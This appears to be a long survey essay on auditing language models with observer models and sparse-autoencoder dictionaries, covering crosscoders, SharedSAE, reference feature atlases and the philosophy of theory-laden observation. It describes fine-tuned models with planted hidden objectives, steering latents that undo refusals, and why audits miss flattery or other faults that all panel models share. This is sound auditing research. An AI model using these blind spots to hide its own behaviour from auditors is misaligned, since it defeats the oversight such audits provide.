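Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matching latents are arranged the same way in different models, for example whether the direction for "January" is close to the one for "February" and far from the one for "anger" in each model. They paired latents by the correlation of their values on 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, then compared the paired directions using SVCCA, which finds the best linear match between two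 sets of vectors.

For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of latents. A stricter measure, based on the distances between directions, gave only 0.195. A group of 24 latents about emotions matched especially well between two Pythia models, with an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. Latents about countries also matched well between the Pythia models, but not clearly better than chance between two Gemma models.

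These scores describe only the latents that passed several filters. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to spaces or punctuation, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several latents matched the same one. About 20% of the pairs typically remained, but only 7% did in a comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. They write that a notable fraction of features are specific to one dictionary. Since Paulo and Belrose found large differences even between dictionaries for the same model, an unmatched latent may reflect how the dictionary was trained rather than a difference between the models.

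Later work suggests that comparing separately trained dictionaries underestimates how much models share. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four small models from different families. Its latents correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as latents from separate dictionaries matched after training. The jointly trained dictionary in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) kept the 32 most active latents for each input. Any two models had about 24 of these in common, even when one model's activations had not been used to train the dictionary.

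### Why matching favors common features

Correlations between latents are most informative about features that occur often. Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs of latents and found that pairs with correlations near 1 mostly represented very simple features, such as a particular word, suffix or punctuation mark. Pairs for more complex themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Pairs with the lowest correlations mostly had no clear meaning. GPT-4o's complexity ratings supported this pattern.

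Auditors mostly care about the complex and rare cases. Suppose a latent responds to encouragement of self-harm and is active at one token in one of every thousand answers. With 300 tokens per answer, that is one token in 300,000. About 90% of 30,000-token samples would contain no activations to correlate. A sample of a million tokens would contain about three, too few to estimate the correlation reliably.

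The errors can go in either direction. If two latents, one from each model, are active only at the same single token in the sample, their correlation is 1, even if they generally respond to different things. Mamba's dictionaries contain almost 590,000 latents in total, so such accidental matches are possible. Choosing the best match from so many candidates pushes the correlation up even for common features.

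The choice of text has a similar effect. Both teams used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that contains far more news and discussion than conversations with AI assistants, so a latent for falsely claiming to have run code would seldom have been active. Lan and colleagues' keyword filter could also discard true matches for abstract behaviors. For example, if one model's latent for flattery is strongest on "brilliant" and "genius" and another's on "wonderful" and "insightful", the two latents share no keyword.

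Averages then make the gap harder to see. Imagine that reader A has 1,000 latents, 950 for common properties and 50 for rare harmful behaviors. If the common latents have an average correlation of 0.8 with their best matches in reader B, and the harmful ones only 0.1, the overall average is

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765

If B had matched the harmful latents as well as it matched the others, the average would have been 0.8. A researcher would probably call both results strong evidence of universality, although in the first case B may lack every feature the audit needs.

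Models may still share many rare features, but there is little evidence either way. Ognev and colleagues found that all four of their models used most latents in the joint dictionary about equally often, despite having different tokenizers. But this result is for the whole dictionary, and the training encouraged the models to activate the same latents, so it doesn't show how often models share rare features. The two 2024 studies compared only models with the same tokenizer, mostly close relatives such as two versions of Gemma, so an auditor choosing between a Llama reader and a Qwen reader can learn little from them.

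A more direct test would train a probe on each candidate reader's activations to distinguish texts with the behavior from texts without it. If the probe worked for one reader and failed for another, the two would differ in a way that matters for an audit, whatever the CKA between them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana ran a test of this kind with probes for true and false statements, and models from different families often misclassified different statements.

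### What remains of the optimistic argument

The first step of the argument is partly true for models reading text. Language models that process the same text represent its overall structure in very similar ways, but researchers dispute whether this similarity grows as models improve.

Similarity measures give little weight to the features that an audit may depend on, so two observer models can match almost perfectly on average while one of them has no feature for a rare, harmful behavior. Even when both models represent the behavior, their reports will differ if only one model's dictionary has a latent for it.

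The similarities between models are still useful for auditing. A reader processes text that another model has already written, and the auditor ignores what the reader would write next. If Usama and Chang are right that models are most alike in how they take in a text, readers depend mainly on what models have in common. However, Usama and Chang examined only the last token of a problem, while an auditor collects activations throughout an answer. It is also unclear whether a layer such as the fiftieth of Llama 3.3 70B's eighty would count as before or after the decision.

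The choice of reader probably matters least for properties that are very common in ordinary text, such as apologies, tables, warnings and offers of help, because representing them greatly helps a model predict text. It probably matters more for properties that seldom help with prediction or that require special knowledge, such as a slur in a language with few speakers, a subtly wrong dose of an uncommon drug or a security hole in an obscure programming language. Two readers with nearly identical scores on every similarity measure could still differ on all three.

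Complete convergence would also limit audits, because observer models that represented every text identically would fail to detect the same behaviors. Replacing one with another could then never reveal what the first did not detect. The most accurate models already tend to share wrong answers.

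## Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Training a single dictionary on several models avoids having to match separately trained dictionaries. An auditor can look for latents that only the target model uses, or reuse labels written for older models.

These methods need the target's activations, so they don't apply to a model available only through its outputs.

### The crosscoder

The basic design is the *crosscoder*, which Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic introduced in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Models A and B process the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations x_A and x_B into one list of latent values a. From that list it rebuilds both activations:

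x̂_A = D_A a + b_A

x̂_B = D_B a + b_B

Each latent i has a direction in each model, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. In the original version, training minimizes

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

This adapts the usual loss for a sparse autoencoder to two models. The lengths of a latent's two directions show which model it describes. Their *relative norm*,

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

is near 0.5 if the latent helps to rebuild both models' activations, near 1 if it helps only with A's and near 0 if it helps only with B's. If A is a new model and B an older one, the latents near 1 are candidates for what has changed.

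Early studies used crosscoders only to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply them to models with different designs, whose tokenizers may divide the same text differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The method extends the shorter run of tokens until both runs cover the same characters, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. If it finds no match, it drops the rest of the text. This happened in 8 of 1,000 texts for one pair of models. Six of the eight contained special characters, such as curly quotation marks or the symbols that programs use to draw boxes. The loss may be larger for transcripts of AI agents, which contain a lot of program output.

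A more serious problem is that training favors shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, trace this to the limited size of the dictionary. Suppose that, for each model it describes, a latent reduces the error by 5 and adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. A latent for tables, which both models represent, lowers the total loss by 2 × (5 − 2) = 6. A latent for a habit that only the target has lowers it by 3. If there is room for only one more latent, training will therefore favor the one for tables. A latent that covered two unrelated habits of the target could lower the loss by up to 6, so the latents that are exclusive to one model tend to mix several features.

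When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two small Claude models, the latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The same pattern appeared with synthetic data when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared by both models and gave them a lower sparsity penalty, so that these would account for most of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then became easier to interpret. They describe all of this work as preliminary.

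### SharedSAE

SharedSAE (Ognev and colleagues, September 2026) is designed to encourage latents that are shared across models, so that researchers can label a latent once and reuse the label for other models. It covers four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Its dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time.

During joint selection, all four models use the same 128 latents for a given stretch of text. Each model's encoder produces a list of latent values a_m. The method divides each list by its overall size, adds the four lists together and keeps the 128 largest entries of

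Σ_m a_m / ‖a_m‖

Gemma's activations are far larger than the other models', so without the division they supplied 93% of the total in one test. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents by itself, which lets an auditor later run the target without the other three models. Training also requires each model's latent values to rebuild the other models' activations, which pushes each latent to represent the same thing in every model.

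When each model selected its own latents, SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the activations. Separate dictionaries explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much. The median correlation of a shared latent's values between models was 0.785, compared with 0.428 for matched latents from separate dictionaries. The researchers also labeled 90 latents four times, using each model's examples separately, and 88 got the same concept every time.

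One dictionary can evidently describe four models well, but joint selection works against the features an auditor is looking for, which are those the models don't share. Suppose one place is left among the 128. A latent for a habit of the target has a value of 0.15 in the target's list and 0 in the other three, while a latent for a common topic has 0.05 in all four. The topic latent is selected because its total is 0.20 and the habit latent's is 0.15, although the habit latent is three times as strong in the target. The auditor also can't find latents specific to one model by comparing norms across models, because SharedSAE gives every latent a direction of length 1 in every model.

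Ognev and colleagues tested latents that seemed to belong to one model and found only 24 (0.07% of the dictionary) to which the other models didn't respond, 21 of them Gemma's. The training objective affects how much sharing appears, so this small number doesn't show that the models have almost nothing of their own. In an earlier version, removing the requirement that each model's values rebuild the others' activations lowered the median correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70, but barely changed the variance explained (from 94.5% to 94.3% of what separate dictionaries explained). The same activations can therefore be described as more or less shared with about equal accuracy.

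A shared latent can also hide a difference in behavior. Ognev and colleagues scored each latent's effect on the models' outputs, and the scores correlated at only 0.48 on average between models. For example, two models might both activate a latent for questions about explosives, even though one refuses and the other gives instructions.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed a *dedicated feature crosscoder* to make differences between two models easier to find. Before training, they divide the dictionary into latents reserved for model A, latents reserved for model B and shared latents. Only a model's own reserved latents and the shared ones can help rebuild its activations. A latent reserved for A has a direction of length 0 in B, so it can form even if it does nothing to reduce B's error.

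They first tested this on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two artificial models. The dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or the remedy proposed by Mishra-Sharma's team. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, which is probably the usual situation with real models. But it also generally produced more false positives, meaning reserved latents that matched a shared concept or no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than following a false lead.

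Their main comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, used a dictionary of 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. One latent reserved for Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Claude Opus 4.1 labeled this latent only by topic (human rights issues in China, dissent and the persecution of activists), and the researchers found its effect on behavior by steering the model. Qwen normally declined to explain the significance of June 4, 1989, when the Chinese army suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. When the researchers strengthened the latent, Qwen defended the government's actions as a way to maintain social stability. When they weakened it, Qwen described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian deaths.

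A latent reserved for Llama had a comparable effect in favor of the United States. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, steering with either latent changed its own model's answers and had almost no effect on the other model.

In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in the OpenAI model for refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model cite copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it made the model attempt to reproduce protected texts, though it mostly invented them. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political latents, but they hadn't known about the copyright difference in advance. They also found a latent for the Chinese Communist Party's positions in the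 DeepSeek model. Because that model is built on Qwen3-8B, this only weakly confirms the first result.

Some findings depended on the random seed and on how many latents the researchers reserved. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, they found the following:

| Latent | Standard crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party's positions | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 seeds |
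| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 seeds |
| China's lending to poorer countries | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Taiwan's status | No | No | No | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Hong Kong's status | No | No | No | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Origins of Covid-19 | No | No | No | 1 of 3 seeds |

The standard crosscoder did form a latent for the Party's positions, but 1,897 other latents had a more one-sided relative norm, so an auditor who examined only the thousand most one-sided would have missed it.

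### Exclusive latents that are not differences in behavior

Most of the reserved latents don't correspond to any known difference in behavior. To test whether a latent was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version and had Claude rate how similar the effects were, with less similar effects giving a higher exclusivity score. In one case, the original direction made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated one made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The highest-scoring latents included a Llama latent for descriptions of hiking trails and a Qwen latent for leap-year calculations, though either model can presumably discuss both topics. A high score therefore shows only that the direction has no simple counterpart in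 the other model. As Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, the other model may still represent the same concept in a different way.

The reserved sets for both models contained latents for safety topics, including hacking instructions, explicit sexual content and medical misinformation, yet the models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the models implement the same behavior through different mechanisms. Mishra-Sharma's synthetic data suggest a simpler possibility. When a feature was sometimes active in one artificial model and not in the other, the crosscoder tended to represent it as two exclusive latents, one for each model. The same could happen with real models if both have a feature for hacking instructions but it activates at slightly different points in a text.

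The search for differences also depends on an observer model. Qwen's reserved set had 5,129 latents with usable labels and Llama's had 4,133, too many to examine by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 read examples for each latent and flagged those that might involve harm, using a list that included discrimination, censorship and deception. It flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. It probably wouldn't have flagged a latent for a new habit that didn't seem harmful, such as ending every answer with an offer of help, so nobody would have examined that latent.

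An auditor could also train a dedicated crosscoder on two candidate reader models instead of on the target, which would require only text from the target. The latents reserved for one reader would then suggest what the other might miss. But the list of these latents would be far too long if it contained as many duplicates as the list for Llama and Qwen, so the auditor would still have to test whether each behavior is undetectable with the other reader.

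### The reference feature atlas

A crosscoder for two models must be retrained whenever either model changes. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose training one dictionary on a panel of four models, freezing it and comparing every later target with it. They call the frozen dictionary an *atlas*. They built two atlases from a pool of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one without Mistral and one without Qwen2.5, and treated the omitted model as the new target in each case.

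To examine a target, the auditor runs it and all four panel models on the same text. The panel's activations determine the values z of the atlas's 65,536 latents. The target gets no encoder. The auditor only fits a matrix D, the *target decoder*, so that

ĥ = Dz

is as close as possible to the target's activation h. The panel models are in effect readers of the text, and D translates their joint description into the target's activation space. The auditor then trains a second sparse autoencoder on the part that the translation misses:

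r = h − Dz

Because the atlas stays the same, its labels do too, and only the latents of the second dictionary need new ones.

Fitting D on text that shows the target's hidden habit can remove the habit from the residual. Suppose the panel has a latent for desserts that takes the value 1 in any text about them, and the target's activation on ordinary dessert text is (2, 0). Fitting D on that text gives the latent the direction (2, 0). If the target secretly promotes a brand of dessert, its activation on its own answers might be (2, 1.5), which leaves a residual of (0, 1.5) for the second dictionary to describe. But if the auditor had fitted D on those answers, the direction would have been (2, 1.5) and the residual zero. Wu and Che avoid this by fitting D only on neutral text, though D could still capture a habit that also affects the target's activations on neutral text.

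Wu and Che tested the fit by replacing the target's activations with Dz and measuring how much the target's next-token predictions changed. For Qwen, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was about 0.18 when it belonged to the panel and 1.25 when it didn't. Mistral fitted much better than Qwen from outside the panel, with a divergence of 0.43, about the same as the worst-fitting panel member's. They interpret the gap for Qwen as a measure of how much of the model the panel doesn't cover.

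However, the atlas left 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained when Qwen was left out of the panel, and 53% even when Qwen was included. Most of the 73% residual would therefore exist even if the panel covered Qwen completely.

The lack of an encoder for the new model may also lead the residual dictionary to include latents for things that the panel models represent too. Ognev and colleagues tested this kind of setup by attaching a left-out Gemma model to their own frozen dictionary. When they trained only a new decoder, as Wu and Che do, the dictionary explained 79.5% as much variance as a separate dictionary for Gemma. When they also trained an encoder, without changing the shared latents, the figure rose to 98.4%.

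### Planted objectives in the residual

Wu and Che tested the method on planted behaviors by fine-tuning Mistral and Qwen to pursue three objectives, one at a time. The models learned to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, or to bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion. For each objective, they trained a residual dictionary on the target's answers to two groups of prompts, one that brings out the objective and one that doesn't. They then ranked the latents by how much more active each latent was on the first group.

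A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three for each target model). In the two baselines for the Mistral targets, the best latent for the objective had an average rank of 12 in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9 in a crosscoder trained on each target paired with Llama. Neither baseline was trained for Qwen.

The top-ranked latents also influenced the behavior. The targets initially pursued their objective in every answer to the relevant prompts, but in none once Wu and Che pushed the activations strongly enough against the directions of the top six latents. This intervention could also make the answers generic, so they treat it as a diagnostic test and not as a way to repair a model.

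Finding the objectives was easier than it would be in a real audit, because the researchers already knew which prompts would bring them out. A judge reading the answers to those prompts would probably have noticed Lunaria Mousse as well. An auditor who looks through the top 20 latents would also see the ones ranked 9 and 12. The comparison may not isolate the benefit of subtracting the panel's description. Wu and Che list 400 million tokens of training for each baseline but only 360 transcripts for the residual dictionary. A dictionary trained on transcripts full of Lunaria Mousse is more likely to form a latent for it, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same transcripts would be a fairer comparison.

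### What counts as normal for a panel

Wu and Che acknowledge that anything all the panel members share counts as normal and won't appear in the residual. Suppose the target and all four panel models have learned to flatter their users. The atlas will probably have a latent for flattering passages, and D will map it to the target's representation of flattery. Subtracting Dz then removes the flattery before the second dictionary is trained. The auditor could still detect the flattery by checking how often the atlas's flattery latent is active on the target's answers, but nothing would mark it as unusual.

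This limit matters because capable models tend to share many faults. Wu and Che discuss building a panel from models that have passed a safety review. The residual would then show what the reviewed models don't account for, and a fault that reviewers missed in all of them would count as normal in every later audit.

This can happen even if no panel member behaves like the target. The panel models process text the target wrote, so a model that never flatters can still supply a latent for flattery. The residual is the part of the target's activations that the panel's description of a text fails to predict, so it can omit behavior that only the target exhibits.

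In their largest example, Wu and Che compared the targets' answers to 96 political prompts with their answers to 96 neutral prompts about institutions. In the atlas, both Qwen and Mistral activated latents for topics such as public order, civil liberties and elections. Qwen's residual contained further latents for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put law and order above individual rights.

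Steering against this group of latents reduced Qwen's refusal rate from 100% to 64% on one set of prompts. On another, it reduced the share of answers that emphasized law and order over individual rights from 100% to 42%. It had essentially no effect on answers to 100 unrelated questions about subjects such as mathematics and cooking. The latents evidently influence how Qwen handles these topics, but an auditor would also have to ask the other models the same questions to show that Qwen's behavior is unusual.

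The latents count as anomalous only relative to the panel, which consisted of Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. Wu and Che describe all four as Western-trained and note that a panel with closer relatives of Qwen might have absorbed the same framing. In that case, the audit would not have reported the framing as outside the panel, even though Qwen's activations and answers would have been the same.

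Mistral's results support this reading. When Mistral was the target and Qwen belonged to the panel, Mistral's residual also contained political latents, which concerned the denial of protest permits in the name of public order, surveillance as a response to terrorism, and sanctions as diplomatic pressure. Qwen therefore isn't the only model with political latents in its residual, although the two models' latents differed in content.

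Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison treats the two models symmetrically, so it could report both Qwen's support for the Chinese government and Llama's American exceptionalism. An audit that compares a target model with a panel can flag only the target's behavior as unusual. If the panel had consisted of Llama and three other American models that shared its view of the United States, an audit of Qwen would have treated that view as part of the baseline.

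## What philosophers mean by theory-laden observation

In Wu and Che's audit, whether Qwen's political latents count as unusual depends on the panel. Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem with human observers for more than a century. They call an observation *theory-laden* if it depends on theoretical assumptions. The worry is that scientists with rival theories might observe different things, so no observation could settle which theory is right.

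The French physicist Pierre Duhem made an early version of the argument in 1906. A visitor to a laboratory sees an iron bar swing and a spot of light move along a scale, but the physicist running the experiment says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. He has to rely on theories of electricity and magnetism to infer the resistance from the movement of the light. If those theories are wrong, his measurement may be wrong too.

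In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson extended the argument from instruments to eyesight. He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho believed that the sun circles the earth, and Kepler believed that the earth circles the sun. The same light reaches their eyes, but Tycho sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from it. Hanson thought it too easy to say that they make the same observation and interpret it differently. Without knowledge, he wrote, a person would be "a blind computer harnessed to a brainless photoplate". Feser (2025) points out that Hanson did not conclude that people with different beliefs can never see the same thing.

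Thomas Kuhn went further in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), arguing that a scientist's *paradigm*, the theories and methods learned in training, affects what the scientist sees. Paul Feyerabend argued in the same period that theories determine what observation terms mean. He also held that science doesn't need human perception, because the output of suitable measuring equipment would test a theory just as well. On that view, the debate also applies to machine observers.

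### Perception, meaning, instruments and salience

These arguments combine several claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) discusses separately.

One meaning of theory-laden observation is that people's expectations affect what they perceive. Kuhn relied on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who briefly showed people playing cards, including impossible ones such as a black four of hearts. People at first mistook the impossible cards for normal ones, such as a red four of hearts, and described them correctly only after seeing them repeatedly.

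Theory can also affect what words mean. Someone who thinks of heat as a fluid and someone who thinks of it as the motion of molecules may both report a temperature of 40 °C but mean different things by "temperature".

Measurements made with an instrument depend on assumptions about how it works. In the 19th century, Hermann von Helmholtz wanted to know how fast an impulse travels along a nerve, but the time was too short to perceive. He had an electric current deflect a needle while the impulse traveled, and calculated the time from the size of the deflection, assuming the two were proportional. If they weren't, his result would have been wrong however carefully he read the needle.

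Finally, theory affects *salience*, or what people consider worth recording. Kuhn argued that a follower of Aristotle watching a pendulum would have recorded the weight of the stone, its starting height and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo recorded the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Values can have the same effect. Some studies of low-risk births in the United States found home births less safe than hospital births, but left out caesarean sections, which are more common in hospitals. The researchers had decided what counted as a harm before comparing any data.

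Salience can be hard to tell apart from perception. In 1875, Arthur Worthington began drawing the splashes made by falling drops, and drew them as symmetrical. When he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find irregular splashes. His old drawings included some irregular splashes too, which he had dismissed as accidents.

Observers can often correct such effects. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants in Vienna reported flashes on a screen that was supposed to light up when particles hit it, while Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge saw none in similar experiments. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Vienna and secretly alternated the normal setup with one in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both setups. Both sides could understand this test without giving up their theories, so everyone involved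 agreed to reject the assistants' data.

### Fodor and Churchland on perception

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that Hanson and Kuhn had exaggerated how far beliefs affect perception. His main evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads. People who know that the lines are equal still see them as unequal.

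In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) accepted that perception involves inference. A flat image on the retina could come from many different scenes, so the visual system has to use assumptions to select one. But perception would depend on a scientist's theories only if the visual system also had access to them, and the illusion suggests that it doesn't. Fodor proposed that perception works through *modules*, each of which draws on a small, fixed body of information. A module for understanding speech, for example, needs information about which words are nouns, since nouns have no distinctive sound, but not about whether a sentence is likely to be said in a philosophy lecture.

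On this account, people with very different theories can see the same thing and still believe different things about it. A module only supplies a hypothesis, which the person accepts or rejects in light of everything they know. Modules also have a limited vocabulary, so their hypotheses can describe something as red but never as a proton.

Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that shared assumptions are still assumptions. If evolution has built the same theory into everyone, the result is "a universal dogmatism", and people will agree even where the theory is false. He also argued that training can change perception. People who wear lenses that turn everything upside down adapt within about a week, although knowing about the lenses doesn't help at first. Even if sensations never changed, people could learn to describe them with different concepts.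 A trained musician hears a particular chord where others hear a pleasant sound.

In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (1988), Fodor answered that perception only has to be neutral on the question in dispute, not free of all bias, and that assumptions about how solid objects project onto the retina have no bearing on most scientific disputes. He explained the adaptation to lenses as the kind of hand-eye adjustment that growing children need anyway, and noted that people adapt much less if they can't move about and handle things. He suggested that the musician may have learned new labels for the same experience, but admitted that nobody knew how far years of training could change perception.

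*Two Types of Theories* (1995) argues that both sides should separate high-level theories, which people can adopt directly, from low-level ones, which they acquire only through training. The distinction removes part of the disagreement, since Churchland never claimed that adopting a belief was enough to change what someone sees. The rest depends on how often the built-in assumptions matter, which has to be settled case by case.

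### Data and phenomena

James Bogen and James Woodward thought both sides gave too much attention to perception. Their 1988 paper, *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguishes *data*, such as individual thermometer readings, from *phenomena*, such as the fact that lead melts at about 327 °C. Researchers estimate the melting point, which nobody observes itself, by averaging many readings. These differ slightly because of impurities, the thermometer and the moment at which someone notices the melting. A theory of molecules can explain why lead melts at about 327 °C, but not why a particular reading was 327.4 °C. The important question is therefore whether the inference from data to phenomenon is reliable, and a theory of perception doesn't answer that.

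Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025) dispute part of this account in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*. They argue that data can lead directly to theoretically grounded models, and that such models can predict or explain data.

The distinction is nevertheless useful for audits. A judge's verdicts on individual answers are data, and a tendency of the target to flatter its users is a phenomenon. Bogen and Woodward's averaging works only if there is no systematic error. If thermometer readings typically vary by 0.5 °C, the average of 100 readings will typically be within about 0.05 °C of the value around which they vary. But if the thermometer reads 2 °C too high on average, the average of the readings will be about 2 °C too high, however many are taken. Similarly, if a judge counts ordinary politeness as flattery, collecting more answers makes its estimate more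 precise but not more accurate.

### How theory-laden observations can still refute theories

An observation that depends on one theory can be evidence against another. Kosso (1998) says in *Observation* that a test can avoid circularity when the theory behind the observation is independent of the theory being tested. An astronomer who uses a telescope to refute a theory about planets relies on optics, which the rival theories of planets usually don't dispute.

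Even relying on the theory under test isn't always a problem. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with drops of oil, he assumed that electric charge comes in equal units. But as Woodward has argued, the experiment could still have produced charges that didn't fit any single unit. Similarly, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about what happens when something burns, yet they used the same test on gas samples and reported the same water levels. Priestley took the change in level to measure a substance called phlogiston, while Lavoisier took it to measure oxygen.

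Using a theory to make an observation is a problem if assuming the theory guarantees the result. Physicists who detect gravitational waves face this problem because they use general relativity to extract the signal from noisy data. One of their checks is to subtract the predicted signal from the data and see whether the remainder looks like noise. If it doesn't, the theory may be incomplete.

### Instruments that work by different physics

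Agreement between different instruments makes a finding less dependent on the theory behind any one of them. The philosopher Ian Hacking developed this argument in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, partly to dispute Bas van Fraassen's view of what people can observe. According to van Fraassen, people can observe Jupiter's moons through a telescope, because astronauts could go and look at them with the naked eye. But nobody can observe blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, because nobody can shrink to their size.

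Hacking's best-known example is a pattern of small spots, called dense bodies, in platelets. The spots appear under an electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons, and under a fluorescence microscope, which uses light given off by the specimen. If the spots weren't real, two unrelated physical processes would have to produce the same false pattern, which he called a preposterous coincidence. He also thought intervention counts as evidence, so a biologist who can inject fluid into one part of a cell has a further reason to believe that the part exists.

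William Wimsatt generalized the idea in 1981 under the name *robustness*. Something is robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways.

The argument works only if the instruments are unlikely to share the same error. Using instruments that rely on different physical processes helps, but they can still share a specimen or a method of preparing it. From the 1950s, biologists using electron microscopes reported a structure inside bacteria that they named the mesosome. Many laboratories saw it, but most biologists later concluded that the chemicals used to preserve the cells had produced it. Wimsatt warned of a similar problem with mathematical models in biology. A series of models had all suggested that natural selection between groups was weak, but Michael Wade showed in 1978 that they shared simplifying assumptions that favored this result.

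To judge whether two instruments could fail together, scientists need a theory of how each one works, so robustness doesn't remove theory from observation. Robustness can still support a finding if, as in Kosso's argument, the theories of the instruments differ from the theory under test. Other critics question how useful robustness is in practice. Jacob Stegenga argued in 2009 that different methods often give conflicting results, and that robustness offers little guidance when they do. Robert Hudson argued in 2014 that scientists usually trust a finding because they have good reason to trust one particular procedure, and that agreement from a less reliable one adds little.

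Robustness is also a much weaker argument that something is absent. If two microscopes show the same spots, the simplest explanation is that the spots are real, but if neither shows anything, both may lack the necessary resolution. Similarly, if several judges independently report that a target invents citations, it probably does, unless they share a reason for false suspicion. If none of them reports anything unusual, they may all lack a concept they would need to recognize the problem. How much each additional observer contributes depends on how closely its errors are related to those of the others.

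### Theory-ladenness in machine learning

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply these ideas to sparse autoencoders in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and correspond to directions, even though nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to learn. Choosing a TopK or JumpReLU autoencoder adds the assumption that features are seldom both weak and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the wrong assumptions can make this kind of learning impossible, and that researchers are most likely to make them if they believe they are assuming nothing.

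Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss *alien concepts*, which a model uses but people can't understand. If C_M is the set of the model's concepts and C_H the set of people's, alien concepts are in C_M but are not in C_H and can't be translated into it. Their paper is about explaining a model's internal workings, but the notation can be extended to a behavioral audit. If C_O is the set of concepts that the observer can detect and report, an auditor can learn about a behavior only if the concept describing it is in C_O and is either in C_H or translatable into it. The target's own concepts matter less, because the audit relies only on the trace.

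Others disagree about how much theory machine learning needs. Andrews (2025) rejects what she calls the "theory-free ideal", arguing that machine learning can't infer anything without conceptual or theoretical resources. Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine learning and theory-ladenness*, use "theory" more narrowly, to mean knowledge of the science in which a model is applied. They argue that building such models mostly doesn't depend on this knowledge, although the models remain theory-laden in a weak sense. Both views can be right about an audit. A dictionary depends on the assumption that features are sparse, but its makers don't need a theory of how chatbots misbehave.

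### A dictionary as an observation vocabulary

Hanson, Kuhn and Fodor were writing about people, so any comparison with observer models is an analogy. Each form of theory-ladenness has a plausible counterpart in an audit:

| Form | Human example | Counterpart in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | People take a black four of hearts for a red one | The reader has no feature for a behavior |
| Meaning | "Temperature" under two theories of heat | Two judges understand "harmful" differently |
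| Instruments | Helmholtz's needle | The dictionary assumes sparse features |
| Salience | Galileo's choice of measurements | The summary leaves out latents that seem uninteresting |

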